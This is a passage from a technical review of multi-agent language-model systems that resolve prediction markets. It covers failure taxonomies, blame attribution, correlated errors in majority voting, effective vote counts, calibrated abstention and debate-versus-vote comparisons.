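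Pitre and colleagues' overlap scores are harder to interpret. Each score is the number of labels that annotators shared divided by the number of different labels they used, with no correction for chance. One broad category, failure to recover from a mistake, applied to 94.9% of the failed debates, so annotators could agree on it without reading closely. That category also nearly restates the result, since a debate that ends in a wrong answer has by definition not recovered.

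Many of MAST's modes have little to do with a resolver. An agent that answers once cannot repeat steps or lose the history of a conversation. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) drops the same modes for agents that each keep their own context. Inadequate checking does apply, and so does disobeying the task specification, which an agent does when it invents a criterion. Ignoring another agent's input can happen only in a debate. None of the 14 modes covers evidence that the search failed to find, which may be a resolver's most common problem.

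*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied MAST to three failures in forecasting prediction markets. In the first, a group abandoned a correct minority view, which matched a breakdown in communication. In the second, a chain of agents ended with false confidence, which matched inadequate checking because the later agents had not verified that the earlier evidence had any substance. In the third, a group settled near the midpoint of its members' estimates, a failure that no MAST mode fitted well.

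Wang and colleagues' categories transfer more easily, because they include gaps in the evidence and misunderstood constraints. Their seven annotators each spent over 300 hours, and together they spent at least 45 minutes on each run. At that pace, labelling all 203 of Kota's errors would take about 150 hours, though Kota's records are much shorter.

### Why counting faults is not enough

Faults are common in runs that succeed. Wang and colleagues found harmful errors in 36.9% of successful runs. Pitre and colleagues had a model label 500 successful debates without telling it how they ended, and the model found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Kota's scheme is based only on wrong answers, so it cannot show how often the same faults are harmless.

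| Fault, in Pitre and colleagues' debates | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreement reached too early | 20% | 71% |
| Wrong framing that persists | 8% | 60% |

Evidence matters more than readers might conclude from this table, so designers should not concentrate only on how agents reach agreement. Pitre and colleagues also changed one feature of the system at a time while keeping the questions the same. Giving agents a retrieval tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

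The two results are compatible. The table compares how often agents misused evidence, while the experiment changed how much evidence they could get. Agents with too little evidence may settle early on a wrong answer, and a rater who reads the discussion will label the error premature agreement.

The most frequent fault is not necessarily the most damaging. Gaps in the evidence were the most common fault in Wang and colleagues' runs, but runs with these gaps failed less often than runs with several rarer faults, such as a missed check or settling on one candidate too soon. This is only a correlation, and harder questions may cause both the rarer faults and the failures.

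### Automatic blame

Reading records by hand is slow, so researchers have asked language models to do it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. The best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

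The answer key was also unreliable, since the annotators were uncertain about 15–30% of their labels. The definition also assumes that a single correction is enough. If either of two corrections would work, the earlier step counts as decisive, and if the run needs both, no step does. In the "Star" example, no step would count as the cause of the first agent's answer. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) avoids that problem by treating a set of false claims as the root cause if correcting the whole set and rerunning the agent makes the answer right.

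Newer methods are more accurate. On the same collection, *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports 77.6% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 29.3% in identifying the step at fault in systems designed by people. In systems generated by software, the figures are 76.8% and 52.0%. Such a tool would still usually point a developer to the wrong step in a hand-designed system. *MAESTRO* (2026) also found that different models can attribute the same failure to different causes, even with identical inputs and definitions.

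One way to get a trustworthy answer key is to cause the failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays the start of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error, which produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps an inserted error only if it turns success into failure. These labels are much more reliable than a reader's judgment, but each run has a single artificial cause, so a method that does well on the benchmark may still do poorly on failures with two causes.

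Finding the responsible step is easier in a resolver like Kota's because there are only a few steps to check. Rerunning the question with a repaired packet would usually give more convincing evidence than asking a model which step caused the error.

### Unclear criteria

Some errors don't come from the agents. When traders argued over whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy had worn a suit, both sides had the same photographs, so a better search would not have helped. A resolver that answered YES would have disagreed with the payout without misreading any evidence.

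Restating the criteria can identify disputes about the meaning of a word rather than the facts. A tester could give the agents two versions of the rules, one in which a suit means a matching jacket and trousers, and one in which any formal jacket with trousers counts. If the agents answer NO under the first and YES under the second, they understand the facts, and the dispute is about the word. Only whoever writes or interprets the contract can decide which definition the market should have used.

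Wen and colleagues tested whether models can predict disputes from a market's rules. They found disputes in 558 of 140,582 Polymarket markets, or about 0.4%. They gave four models twelve worked examples and the rules of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed markets, and asked which markets would end in a dispute. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that the wording of the rules is not decisive and that disputes come mainly from events, conflicting reports and late confirmation.

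The result suggests that the text carries some information about disputes. GPT-4o scored 40%, far enough below 50% that chance is an unlikely explanation, and reversing its answers would have given 60%, better than any of the four models. Disputes also depend on how the wording and events interact. The word "suit" seems clear until someone wears a dark jacket with trousers that don't match. A model that reads only the rules would have to anticipate that outfit.

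### When the answer key may be wrong

Wen and colleagues' best model matched 89.6% of UMA's rulings on 259 disputed markets, but some of those rulings may be wrong.

Let $a$ be a model's true accuracy and $e$ the share of rulings that are wrong. If each market has one right answer, YES or NO, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the voters', the measured agreement is

$$m=a(1-e)+(1-a)e.$$

With $m$ at 89.6% and 5% of the rulings wrong, the model's true accuracy would be about 94% if its errors were independent of the voters' errors. But the model and the voters may make the same errors, for example by trusting the same misleading report. If the model agreed with every wrong ruling, its true accuracy would be only 84.6%.

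Disagreements that persist across repeated runs are the best place to look for bad rulings. Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs on 249 of the 259 markets and disagreed with UMA on 28, so it must have given the same contrary answer every time on at least 18. Chance variation is a poor explanation for those. Either the model consistently misread the case or UMA's voters got it wrong, and someone would have to read the contract and the evidence to find out which.

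Some questions have no correct YES or NO answer. Two of the four errors in FutureSearch's audit were on questions that its system should have annulled. Counting either YES or NO as correct on such a question rewards a lucky guess, so a benchmark should exclude the question or accept "cannot be resolved" as the answer.

In the KalshiBench study, even a few wrong answer keys would distort the analysis of shared errors. Suppose Kalshi had paid out wrongly on 1% of the 1,189 questions, or about 12. All three agents were right on 73% of the questions. If they did equally well on those 12, about nine of the 114 unanimous errors would be correct answers marked wrong. Anyone who labels the 114 should therefore first check each payout against the source named in the contract.

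## What voting corrects, and when to withhold an answer

The mathematical case for majority voting comes from the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies to questions with two possible answers. It assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and that voters err independently, so that one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. If both assumptions hold, a majority of equally accurate voters is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

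Three agents produce a correct majority if all three are right or exactly two are. If each is right with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p).$$

For $p=0.82$, close to the average of Kota's three agents, the formula gives 91.4%. The actual vote scored 82.9%. (If agents are usually wrong, voting makes things worse. At $p=0.4$, the majority is right only 35% of the time.)

Kota blames the gap on correlated errors. If the agents' errors had been independent, the vote should have given about 102 wrong verdicts on the 1,189 questions, with two wrong agents outvoting a correct one in 95 of them and all three agents wrong in the other seven. Two wrong agents actually outvoted a correct one on 89 questions, close to the expected number, but all three were wrong on 114, so unanimous errors account for the whole shortfall.

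### The limit on choosing among the agents' answers

If every agent is wrong about a question, any rule that picks one of their answers is wrong too. Chen uses this to show that the accuracy of such a rule cannot exceed $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every agent gets wrong. In Kota's study $\beta$ was 9.6%, so the limit is 90.4%. The limit applies to every kind of vote and to a *router*, a program that chooses one model for each question. A system can get past the limit only by giving an answer that no agent gave or by declining to answer.

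Even below the limit, most of the possible gain is hard to get. DeepSeek, the best single model, was wrong on 209 questions. At least one other agent was right on 95 of those, so a perfect method of choosing among the agents' answers would have corrected all 95. The majority vote corrected DeepSeek on 25 questions and wrongly overruled it on 19, for a net gain of six.

Chen tried to do better with routers, which choose a model to answer each question. On a mix of benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and a router that always made the best choice would have scored 96.7%. A router trained to predict the right model from the question's text captured about 9% of that possible gain, and the margin of error included zero. Two more sophisticated routers scored lower than the best model alone. GPT-5-mini, given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the best model.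 Chen concludes that a question's wording does little to help predict which model will be right when the models disagree.

### How many independent votes a panel is worth

The share of agents that are right varies from question to question, and it varies more when their errors are correlated. For $k$ equally accurate agents with an average error correlation of $r$, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of this share as

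$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k}\,\bigl(1+(k-1)r\bigr).$$

Independent agents would have a variance of $p(1-p)$ divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*, the number of independent agents whose vote share would vary as much:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this above $1/r$, or about 2.6.

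Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets. The last column of the table gives an estimate of what the vote would have scored if the models had kept their error patterns but made their errors independently.

| Task | Best single model | Vote of nine | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| More plausible of two explanations (AlphaNLI) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
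| Better of two AI responses (RewardBench) | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Nine models voted on the first dataset, and removing any one of six of them would have improved the vote. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the effective number to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the effective number to 1.94.

Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the gap on the first dataset to some items being harder than others. The true share could be larger, because Kohli measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, and items that are easy for people may be hard for models. Ambiguous items don't explain the whole gap either, since the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

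Kota's three agents had an average correlation of 0.60, which makes them worth about 1.4 independent votes. With the same correlation, even a very large panel would be worth less than 1.7.

The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is right. Suppose that each agent is right 80% of the time overall, in one of two ways:

| Questions | Each agent's chance of being right | Majority of three | Majority of a very large group |
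|---|---|---|---|
| Half easy, half hard | 100% on easy ones, 60% on hard ones | 82.4% | 100% |
| Four fifths ordinary, one fifth misleading | 90% on ordinary ones, 40% on misleading ones | 84.8% | 80% |

The error correlation is 0.25 in both rows, so a very large group is worth four independent votes in both. But on hard questions each agent is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so the majority of a large enough group will be right. On misleading questions, adding agents makes the majority more likely to be wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves in general that the error rate of a very large group approaches the share of questions on which each agent is more likely to be wrong than right.

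Unlucky guessing could explain fewer than half of the 114 unanimous errors, so some of Kota's questions must have been misleading in this sense. More agents reading the same packets would probably not have corrected the errors on those questions.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5% alone. When several models missed a question, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option.

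Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model scored only 74.6%, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting does not help. It would have been a good choice for someone who did not know which model was best. It lost to Gemini both because the models' errors were correlated and because it gave Command R, which was right 57.7% of the time, the same weight as Gemini.

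At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the group "knows" the answer, but it is weak evidence of knowledge that a better voting rule could recover. With four options per question, at least one of 15 independent random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

Some of the hardest questions could not be answered fairly. Two asked about a particular government resolution that the prompt did not include, and another depended on a court ruling issued after the models' training. One had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The missing information is like a retrieval gap and the contradictory option is like a faulty answer key, and polling more models does not fix either problem.

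### Other ways to count the votes

Kota's confidence-weighted vote can differ from a plain majority only when one agent is more confident than the other two combined, which happened on eight of the 211 split questions. The weighted vote was right on seven of them, and the plain majority was right on the other. If both methods were equally likely to be right, a result at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.07).

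The weighted vote also beat DeepSeek by one percentage point, or 12 questions. Kota calls this gain significant but shows no test of it. The published counts imply that the weighted vote was right where DeepSeek was wrong on between 24 and 32 questions, and wrong where DeepSeek was right on 12 fewer. A test on those counts would give a p-value between 0.07 and 0.13. This calculation treats rows from the same market as independent, which makes the evidence for a gain look stronger than it is.

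Another approach is to weight agents by their past accuracy. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) show that if errors are independent once the right answer is fixed, the best weight for an agent on a two-option question is

$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Equally accurate agents get equal weights, which makes the majority vote optimal. Kota's agents would get weights of 1.55, 1.54 and 1.47, so any two would still outvote the third, and the verdicts would not change. But if two agents are each right 70% of the time, a third should overrule them both once its accuracy passes 84.5%.

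Kota suggests weighting by past accuracy within each subject, because one model scored 95.0% on Elections and the weighted vote only 91.3%, a difference of three questions. In Kota's comparisons by subject, the scores labelled as the best single model in each category add up to 979 right answers, one fewer than DeepSeek got alone, so they can't all be the best in their categories. The OpenAI model's total was exactly 979, so the column probably shows that model throughout. The "best single model" figures given earlier for Politics, Companies and other subjects have the same flaw, so the vote's apparent advantage in some of them may be an advantage over one model only.

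The Dawid-Skene method estimates each agent's error pattern without an answer key, using how the agents' answers agree and differ. Kohli found that it lowered the nine-model vote's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on the first dataset and raised it from 88.7% to 89.5% on AlphaNLI. Weighting votes by known accuracy added 0.2 points on the first dataset and nothing on the others. A method that also used the known correlations between judges did better on RewardBench but fell below a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

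Some voting rules use agents' predictions of how others will answer. The *surprisingly popular* rule, designed for human groups, chooses the answer that gets more votes than the members predicted. Ai and colleagues adapted it for models by estimating the predictions from how often the models' answers coincide across many questions. They found that this adaptation did worse than a majority vote, and proposed an inverse version that calculates what each agent would have predicted if it had given a different answer.

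Suppose two of four agents are always right and the other two guess between two options. When both guessers pick the wrong answer, the vote is tied and a majority rule breaks the tie at random. The inverse rule chooses the right answer because the agents' record of agreement shows which pair is reliable. With four real models, the inverse rule raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points over a majority vote on three datasets. Weighting votes by estimated accuracy raised it by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

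With three agents and two options, neither the surprisingly popular rule nor its inverse, as Ai and colleagues define them, can overturn a majority. After a two-to-one split, the inverse rule gives the majority answer a score equal to the rate at which the two agents that chose it usually agree. The other answer gets the negative of that number, so the majority answer can never score lower. Either rule would have returned the majority verdict in Kota's system.

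A system can also change how many votes an answer needs. If a wrong YES does much more harm than a wrong NO, it could require all three agents to say YES. Li and Hai show that correlated errors can change the best threshold, and that modelling the correlation helps to choose it. Kota's figures illustrate how correlation can weaken a unanimity rule. If errors were independent, requiring unanimity would cut false YES verdicts from about 9% of the NO questions to 0.6%. With Kota's actual error counts, assuming they are spread evenly over YES and NO questions, it would cut them only from 17% to 10%.

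### Which errors a vote removes

Voting corrected an isolated error on 122 of Kota's questions and overruled a lone correct agent on 89. Kota did not classify these errors by type, but how each type arises shows when a vote can help.

| Error | When a vote removes it | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval gap | Most agents find the missing page in separate searches | All agents read the same incomplete packet |
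| Timing error | One agent confuses two dates | The sources mislead most agents about the date |
| Fabrication | One agent invents a fact that changes its answer | Other agents reach the same verdict for other reasons |
| Correlated misreading | Only a minority shares the misreading | Most agents share it |
| Deliberation error | The agents vote without seeing one another's answers | The vote comes after the discussion |

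Voting is less likely to filter out fabrications on yes-or-no questions than on open ones. Three agents that invent three different dates will disagree if asked for the date, but they will vote unanimously on a yes-or-no question if each date implies NO. The agents on the "Star" question likewise reached the same NO through different readings of the question.

Separate searches also need a different rule from a majority vote. Suppose an event happened, each of three agents has an independent 60% chance of finding a reliable report of it, and an agent that finds nothing answers NO. A majority finds the report only 65% of the time, but at least one agent finds it 94% of the time. One reliable report should outweigh two failed searches, so the system should verify any report an agent finds instead of counting votes. Without careful verification, a single fabricated source could decide the verdict.

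### Agreement as a warning signal

Even when voting does not improve the verdict, a split vote shows that the verdict may be wrong. Kota divided the questions by whether the three agents agreed and by whether their average stated confidence was above the median of 0.91.

| Agents' answers | Confidence | Questions | Accuracy | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | High | 563 | 97.9% | 12 |
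| Unanimous | Low | 415 | 75.4% | 102 |
| Split | High | 46 | 56.5% | 20 |
| Split | Low | 165 | 58.2% | 69 |

Overall, unanimous verdicts were right 88.3% of the time and split verdicts 57.8%. Equally accurate but independent agents would have been right on 99% of unanimous questions and 82% of split ones. Agreement is therefore evidence that an answer is right, but much weaker evidence than Condorcet's argument suggests. Kohli's nine judges show the same pattern. They were right 90.9% of the time when they all agreed and 63.1% when they did not.

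Agreement can also be a good signal of whether an answer is correct in a panel that often votes for the wrong one. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement among repeated answers from one model can predict accuracy better than agreement among a mixed panel, even when the mixed panel is right more often.

Kota proposes automatically resolving only the 563 confident, unanimous questions (47% of the total) and sending the rest to people. The confidence cutoff of 0.91 is the median of the same data that produced the 97.9% accuracy figure. A median is not tuned to maximise accuracy, so the figure may not be very inflated. But Kota chose the policy after seeing how the groups performed, and a new set of markets could have a different mix of subjects and confidence levels. The policy therefore needs to be tested on questions that were not used to choose it.

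Referring only the split questions to people would require less human review, but would miss 114 of the 203 wrong verdicts. The agents agreed on those 114, so their votes look the same as when they are unanimously right. Gorbett and colleagues measure this problem as the share of one model's errors that a second model exposes by disagreeing. Checking DeepSeek against Llama would have exposed 23% of DeepSeek's errors, and checking it against both other agents would have exposed 45%.

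Referring unanimous answers with below-median confidence to a reviewer would catch 102 of the 114 unanimous errors, but it would greatly increase the reviewer's workload. The expert whom Bosse and colleagues hired to check FutureSearch's resolver took 13 minutes per question on average. At that pace, reviewing only the 211 split questions would take about 46 hours and cover 89 wrong verdicts. Adding the low-confidence unanimous questions would bring the total to 626 questions, about 136 hours and 191 wrong verdicts. If the reviewer were right on 95% of those 626, the whole system's accuracy would be about 96%. A reviewer who read only the same ten extracts would probably do much worse, so referral should include a new search.

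Whether the longer queue is worthwhile depends on the cost of a mistake. If a review costs $c$ and a wrong payout costs $L$, a reliable reviewer is worth using whenever the chance of error exceeds $c/L$. With a $10 review and a $1,000 mistake, the threshold is 1%, so even Kota's confident, unanimous group, with its 2.1% error rate, would need review.

Other signals can reveal errors that the agents share. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on models' internal activity to find false claims that two models both accepted. It ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on familiar data, but only 64–66% of the time on new datasets. Random ranking would score 50%. The detector worked as well with activity from one model as with activity from both, so the improvement came from better use of a single model's activity rather than from comparing two models.

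UMA says its experimental Truth Bot has an *overseer*, a component that reviews each answer and rejects it if traders price the opposite outcome at 85% or more. Traders who had watched Glen Powell host *Saturday Night Live* would presumably have pushed the price towards YES, which would have flagged the agents' unanimous NO. But the system decides which traders get paid, so they could move the price to influence the review. A conflicting price is therefore safer as a reason to search again than as evidence of the answer.

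### Ways of declining to answer

The Truth Bot can answer "Yes", "No", "50-50" or "Too Early". The last option addresses a common cause of disputes. UMA reports that about 2% of the answers proposed to its oracle are disputed, and that more than 80% of those disputes concern answers proposed too early.

The bot's published accuracy figures conflict. Kota gives about 90% in one place and 78% in another. According to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025), the bot is right about 95% of the time "when excluding early or ambiguous cases" and about 78% of the time over all markets. UMA does not give the number of excluded cases, but for both percentages to hold, those cases must make up at least 18% of the markets, even if the bot got every one of them wrong. For a system that can decline to answer, an accuracy figure means little without *coverage*, the share of questions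 the system answers.

The bot also had help with timing because it ran only after a person had proposed an answer, a sign that evidence probably existed. After four failed attempts to produce an acceptable answer, the overseer gives the label "Too Early" and the bot waits, so the label can cover failed searches as well as undecided events. Waiting is right if the event is still undecided, but it doesn't help if the market closed last week and the search keeps missing the decisive page.

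A resolver should therefore distinguish "too early", "not enough evidence" and "no valid answer". It should wait if the event is undecided, search again or refer the question to a person if evidence is missing, and annul the question if it has no valid answer.

FutureSearch's resolver could annul questions, but in practice only its tiebreaker did, and the tiebreaker ran only when the three Gemini agents disagreed. As a result, none of the 1,368 questions on which they agreed was annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate from the audit that about 3.9% of their questions, or some 58 of the 1,499, needed to be annulled. An agent that does annul questions should therefore also check some of the unanimous ones.

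Changing an agent's prompt also affects how often the tiebreaker is used. The two Gemini agents with identical prompts disagreed with each other on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the differently prompted agent on 100 to 102. Varying the prompt is an easy way to send more doubtful questions to review, though Bosse and colleagues did not test whether the extra disagreements were useful.

### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

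A resolver that declines to answer when its confidence is low needs a cutoff, and models' stated confidence is a poor basis for one. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, asked GPT-4 which of two responses people would prefer. Its stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too high.

Their method instead sets the cutoff from results on a *calibration set*, a set of questions with known answers that are separate from the ones the system will face. Starting with the strictest cutoff, it counts the errors among the answers that pass and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. It then loosens the cutoff step by step and stops before the bound exceeds the target. With a chosen probability, such as 90%, the error rate on future answers that pass will be no higher than the target.

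The upper bound matters because a measured error rate can be low by luck. Kota's confident, unanimous group had 12 errors in 563, or 2.1%. If these were independent questions from a fresh calibration set, with the cutoff fixed in advance, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 3.4%, so an operator could promise only 96.6% accuracy rather than the measured 97.9%.

Jung and colleagues compared ways of choosing the cutoff, using the task of predicting which of two summaries people preferred. They aimed for 90% agreement with people and repeated the test 1,000 times, with 500 calibration examples each time.

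| How the system chose its cutoff | Share of cases it judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Took GPT-4's confidence at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Made GPT-4's measured error rate just meet the target | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Used the upper bound, with three models in sequence | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The three models formed a *cascade*. The cheapest judged first, and a case moved to a stronger model only if the weaker one was not confident enough. To estimate confidence, the method had each model imitate several human annotators and measured how much the imitations agreed. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a cascade of this kind judged 79.1% of cases and agreed with people on more than 80% of those. Models cheaper than GPT-4 made 88.1% of the judgments.

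The guarantee holds even if the agents are not independent or their confidence scores are inaccurate. Unanimous errors on the calibration set count towards the bound. If the confidence score separates right from wrong answers poorly, the system refers more questions, but the guarantee still holds.

Later methods also withhold uncertain answers. *SCOPE* (2026) compares pairs of responses and limits the error rate among the comparisons it accepts. It measures confidence with the responses in both orders, so that a preference for whichever comes first cancels out. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first finds a shortlist that very probably contains the right answer, then picks one answer only if it can certify the choice. On a yes-or-no question, the shortlist contains either a single answer, which decides the question, or both answers.

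*From Debate to Decision* (2026) applies a similar shortlist after a debate and acts only if a single answer remains. At its 5% risk setting, it withheld an answer in 81.9% of the cases where the agents had agreed on a wrong one. Its usefulness depends on how often it also withholds an answer when the agents have agreed on a correct one.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes the version closest to market resolution. Its judge decides whether a factual answer is correct, first from memory and then by searching the web if it is not confident enough. It declines if it is still unsure after reading the results. In one test with a 20% error limit, about 45% of cases needed no search.

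The proof by Badshah and colleagues applies to a pair of cutoffs fixed in advance, but their main procedure tries many pairs and keeps the one that answers the most questions. Because trying many pairs makes it more likely that one looks reliable by chance, they also report a stricter version that corrects for the search. A resolver handling large sums should use the stricter version, even though it will decline to answer more often.

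All these guarantees assume that future questions resemble the calibration set. That assumption is less safe for prediction markets, because new kinds of contract keep appearing, and traders who learn which questions a resolver gets wrong could write more of them. The guaranteed error rate is also an average. A resolver could keep its overall error rate below 3% by getting nearly every sports result right while getting a fifth of its company questions wrong. Calibrating each subject separately would prevent this, but Kota's 50 company questions are too few to establish a 3% limit. Even with no errors among the 50, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be nearly 6%.

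## How the design of a debate changes the errors

In Kota's debate, three agents read the same packet, saw one another's answers without names, and voted again after one exchange. Other designs give each agent different documents, let a judge decide, or allow a new search when information is missing. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) sorts designs by the agents' roles, by who sees whose output, and by whether a vote, a judge or a consensus produces the final answer. Tillmann also notes that direct comparisons between designs are rare. For that reason, much of this section combines results from different models and questions.

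### Early gains and a scoring problem

Debate between language models became popular after *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), in which copies of one model answered a question, read one another's responses and revised their own. Debate did better than a single agent on arithmetic, school mathematics, exam questions, short biographies and two tasks about chess moves. The copies almost always ended with the same answer, and it was usually more accurate. They also tended to disagree about facts the model was unsure of and then omit those facts, so the biographies contained fewer false claims. A resolver that answers only YES or NO cannot improve its answer this way, because it has no details to leave out.

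Mathematics seems well suited to debate because agents can check each step. Suppose two agents multiply 17 by 24. Both start with 17 times 20, which is 340, but one then adds 68 for 17 times 4 and gets 408, while the other adds 58 and gets 398. Redoing 17 times 4 exposes the mistake, so agents should move towards the right answer more often than away from it. If agents instead disagree about whether a dark jacket and trousers make a suit, rechecking the argument exposes no false step, and the wrong side may be just as persuasive.

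Some results fit this account. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) compares debates with a single agent on several benchmarks, including CUAD, which tests the reading of legal contracts. On CUAD, the single agent scored 83.4%, while debates among three to seven agents scored about 80% and generated 2.6 to 6 times as much text. Requiring a unanimous answer rather than a majority made little difference. On general exam questions, a debate among seven agents scored up to 92.6%, compared with 90.8% for one agent. The CUAD result is more worrying because a resolver also has to read a contract, although it does not show what a simple vote would have scored.

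Part of the early advantage of debate over voting came from how researchers scored the answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested five copies of a small Qwen model on school mathematics. The vote scored 67.0% and a two-round debate 75.3% with Du and colleagues' method for finding the final number in each response. When the agents had to write their answer in a fixed format, the vote scored 94.0% and the debate 88.7%. The older method had missed many right answers in the text, which reversed the ranking.

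### Why debate may leave beliefs unchanged on average

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of why debate adds so little. In their model, an agent has a weight for each possible answer. The probability that it gives a particular answer equals, on average, that answer's share of the total weight. When it reads other agents' answers, it adds one to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

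Let $A$ be the agent's total weight and $p$ the share on the right answer. The agent then reads $n$ answers, of which $c$ are right. Its new belief in the right answer is

$$p'=\frac{pA+c}{A+n}.$$

If the agents that gave those answers are right with probability $p$ on average, the expected value of $c$ is $np$. The expected new belief is then $(pA+np)/(A+n)$, which equals $p$. Mathematicians call a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value a *martingale*.

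Suppose an agent's weights are 3 to 2 in favour of the right answer, so its belief is 0.60. It reads one answer from a peer that is right 60% of the time. (In the full model it would count its own earlier answer too.)

| Peer's answer | Chance | New weights | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 4 to 2 | 0.667 |
| Wrong | 40% | 3 to 3 | 0.500 |

The expected belief is $0.6\times0.667+0.4\times0.5$, which is still 0.60. Any one exchange helps or hurts, but the gains and losses cancel out on average. Likewise, if an agent leans the wrong way, with weights of 2 to 3, and its peers are equally misled, its expected belief stays at 0.40. In this model, therefore, debate does not correct a correlated misreading on average.

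The result holds only if each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it listens to, as it does when identical copies of a model all see all the answers. This condition fails when an agent with weights of 3 to 2 is paired with a better one at 4 to 1. After one exchange, the weaker agent's expected belief rises from 0.60 to 0.633 and the stronger agent's falls from 0.80 to 0.767. Their average stays at 0.70, and Choi and colleagues prove a similar result for mixed groups in which every agent sees every answer and all have the same total weight. The condition can also fail when agents see only their neighbours in a line or a ring.

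A debate can change how often the majority is right even when it leaves the agents' belief in the correct answer unchanged on average. Three independent agents with a belief of 0.60 produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time. If each then reads all three answers, updates its belief and answers again, the majority is right 64.2% of the time, because the agents now share the same lucky or unlucky evidence. If every agent instead adopted the majority's answer, each agent's accuracy would rise from 60% to 64.8%, but the verdicts would stay the same. Better individual answers after a debate are therefore not enough to show that the debate improved the group's decision.

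The model's most important omission is the agents' reasons. An answer counts the same whether it comes with a sound calculation or a bad guess. If agents can recognise good reasons, right answers should carry more weight. Suppose right answers in the first example count 1.5 times as much as wrong ones because they come with more confidence. A right answer then produces weights of 4.5 to 2, and the expected belief becomes $0.6\times0.692+0.4\times0.5$, or about 0.615. This gain of 1.5 percentage points depends on confidence being a useful guide to accuracy. If wrong answers came with more confidence, the same rule would lower the expected belief.

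### What the comparison with voting found

Choi and colleagues tested groups of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B on seven benchmarks. They tried three debate designs, each with two, three or five rounds. The table gives the highest score among these nine combinations for each benchmark, which slightly overstates how well debate performs.

| Model and test | One agent | Best debate | Vote without debate |
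|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random arithmetic | 81.4% | 84.0% | 99.0% |
| Qwen, school mathematics | 87.1% | 90.3% | 94.0% |
| Qwen, professional medicine | 78.7% | 81.6% | 79.4% |
| Qwen, common sense | 81.5% | 85.7% | 83.0% |
| Qwen, average of seven tests | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama, average of seven tests | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Voting scored higher than debate on average and took far less computing, since a two-round debate among five agents requires 15 answers and the vote uses only the first five. With three GPT-4 agents on four of the benchmarks, voting and debate differed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

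Most of the vote's advantage came from arithmetic and school mathematics, where checkable steps should have favoured debate. On the other five tests, the two-round debate in which every agent saw every answer averaged 70.3% for Qwen, compared with 69.1% for the vote. For Llama, the vote led by 66.1% to 64.7%. Voting probably does well in mathematics because arithmetic slips are scattered over many wrong answers, so the right one easily gets the most votes. Debate may correct the same slips, but it then adds little to what the vote already achieves.

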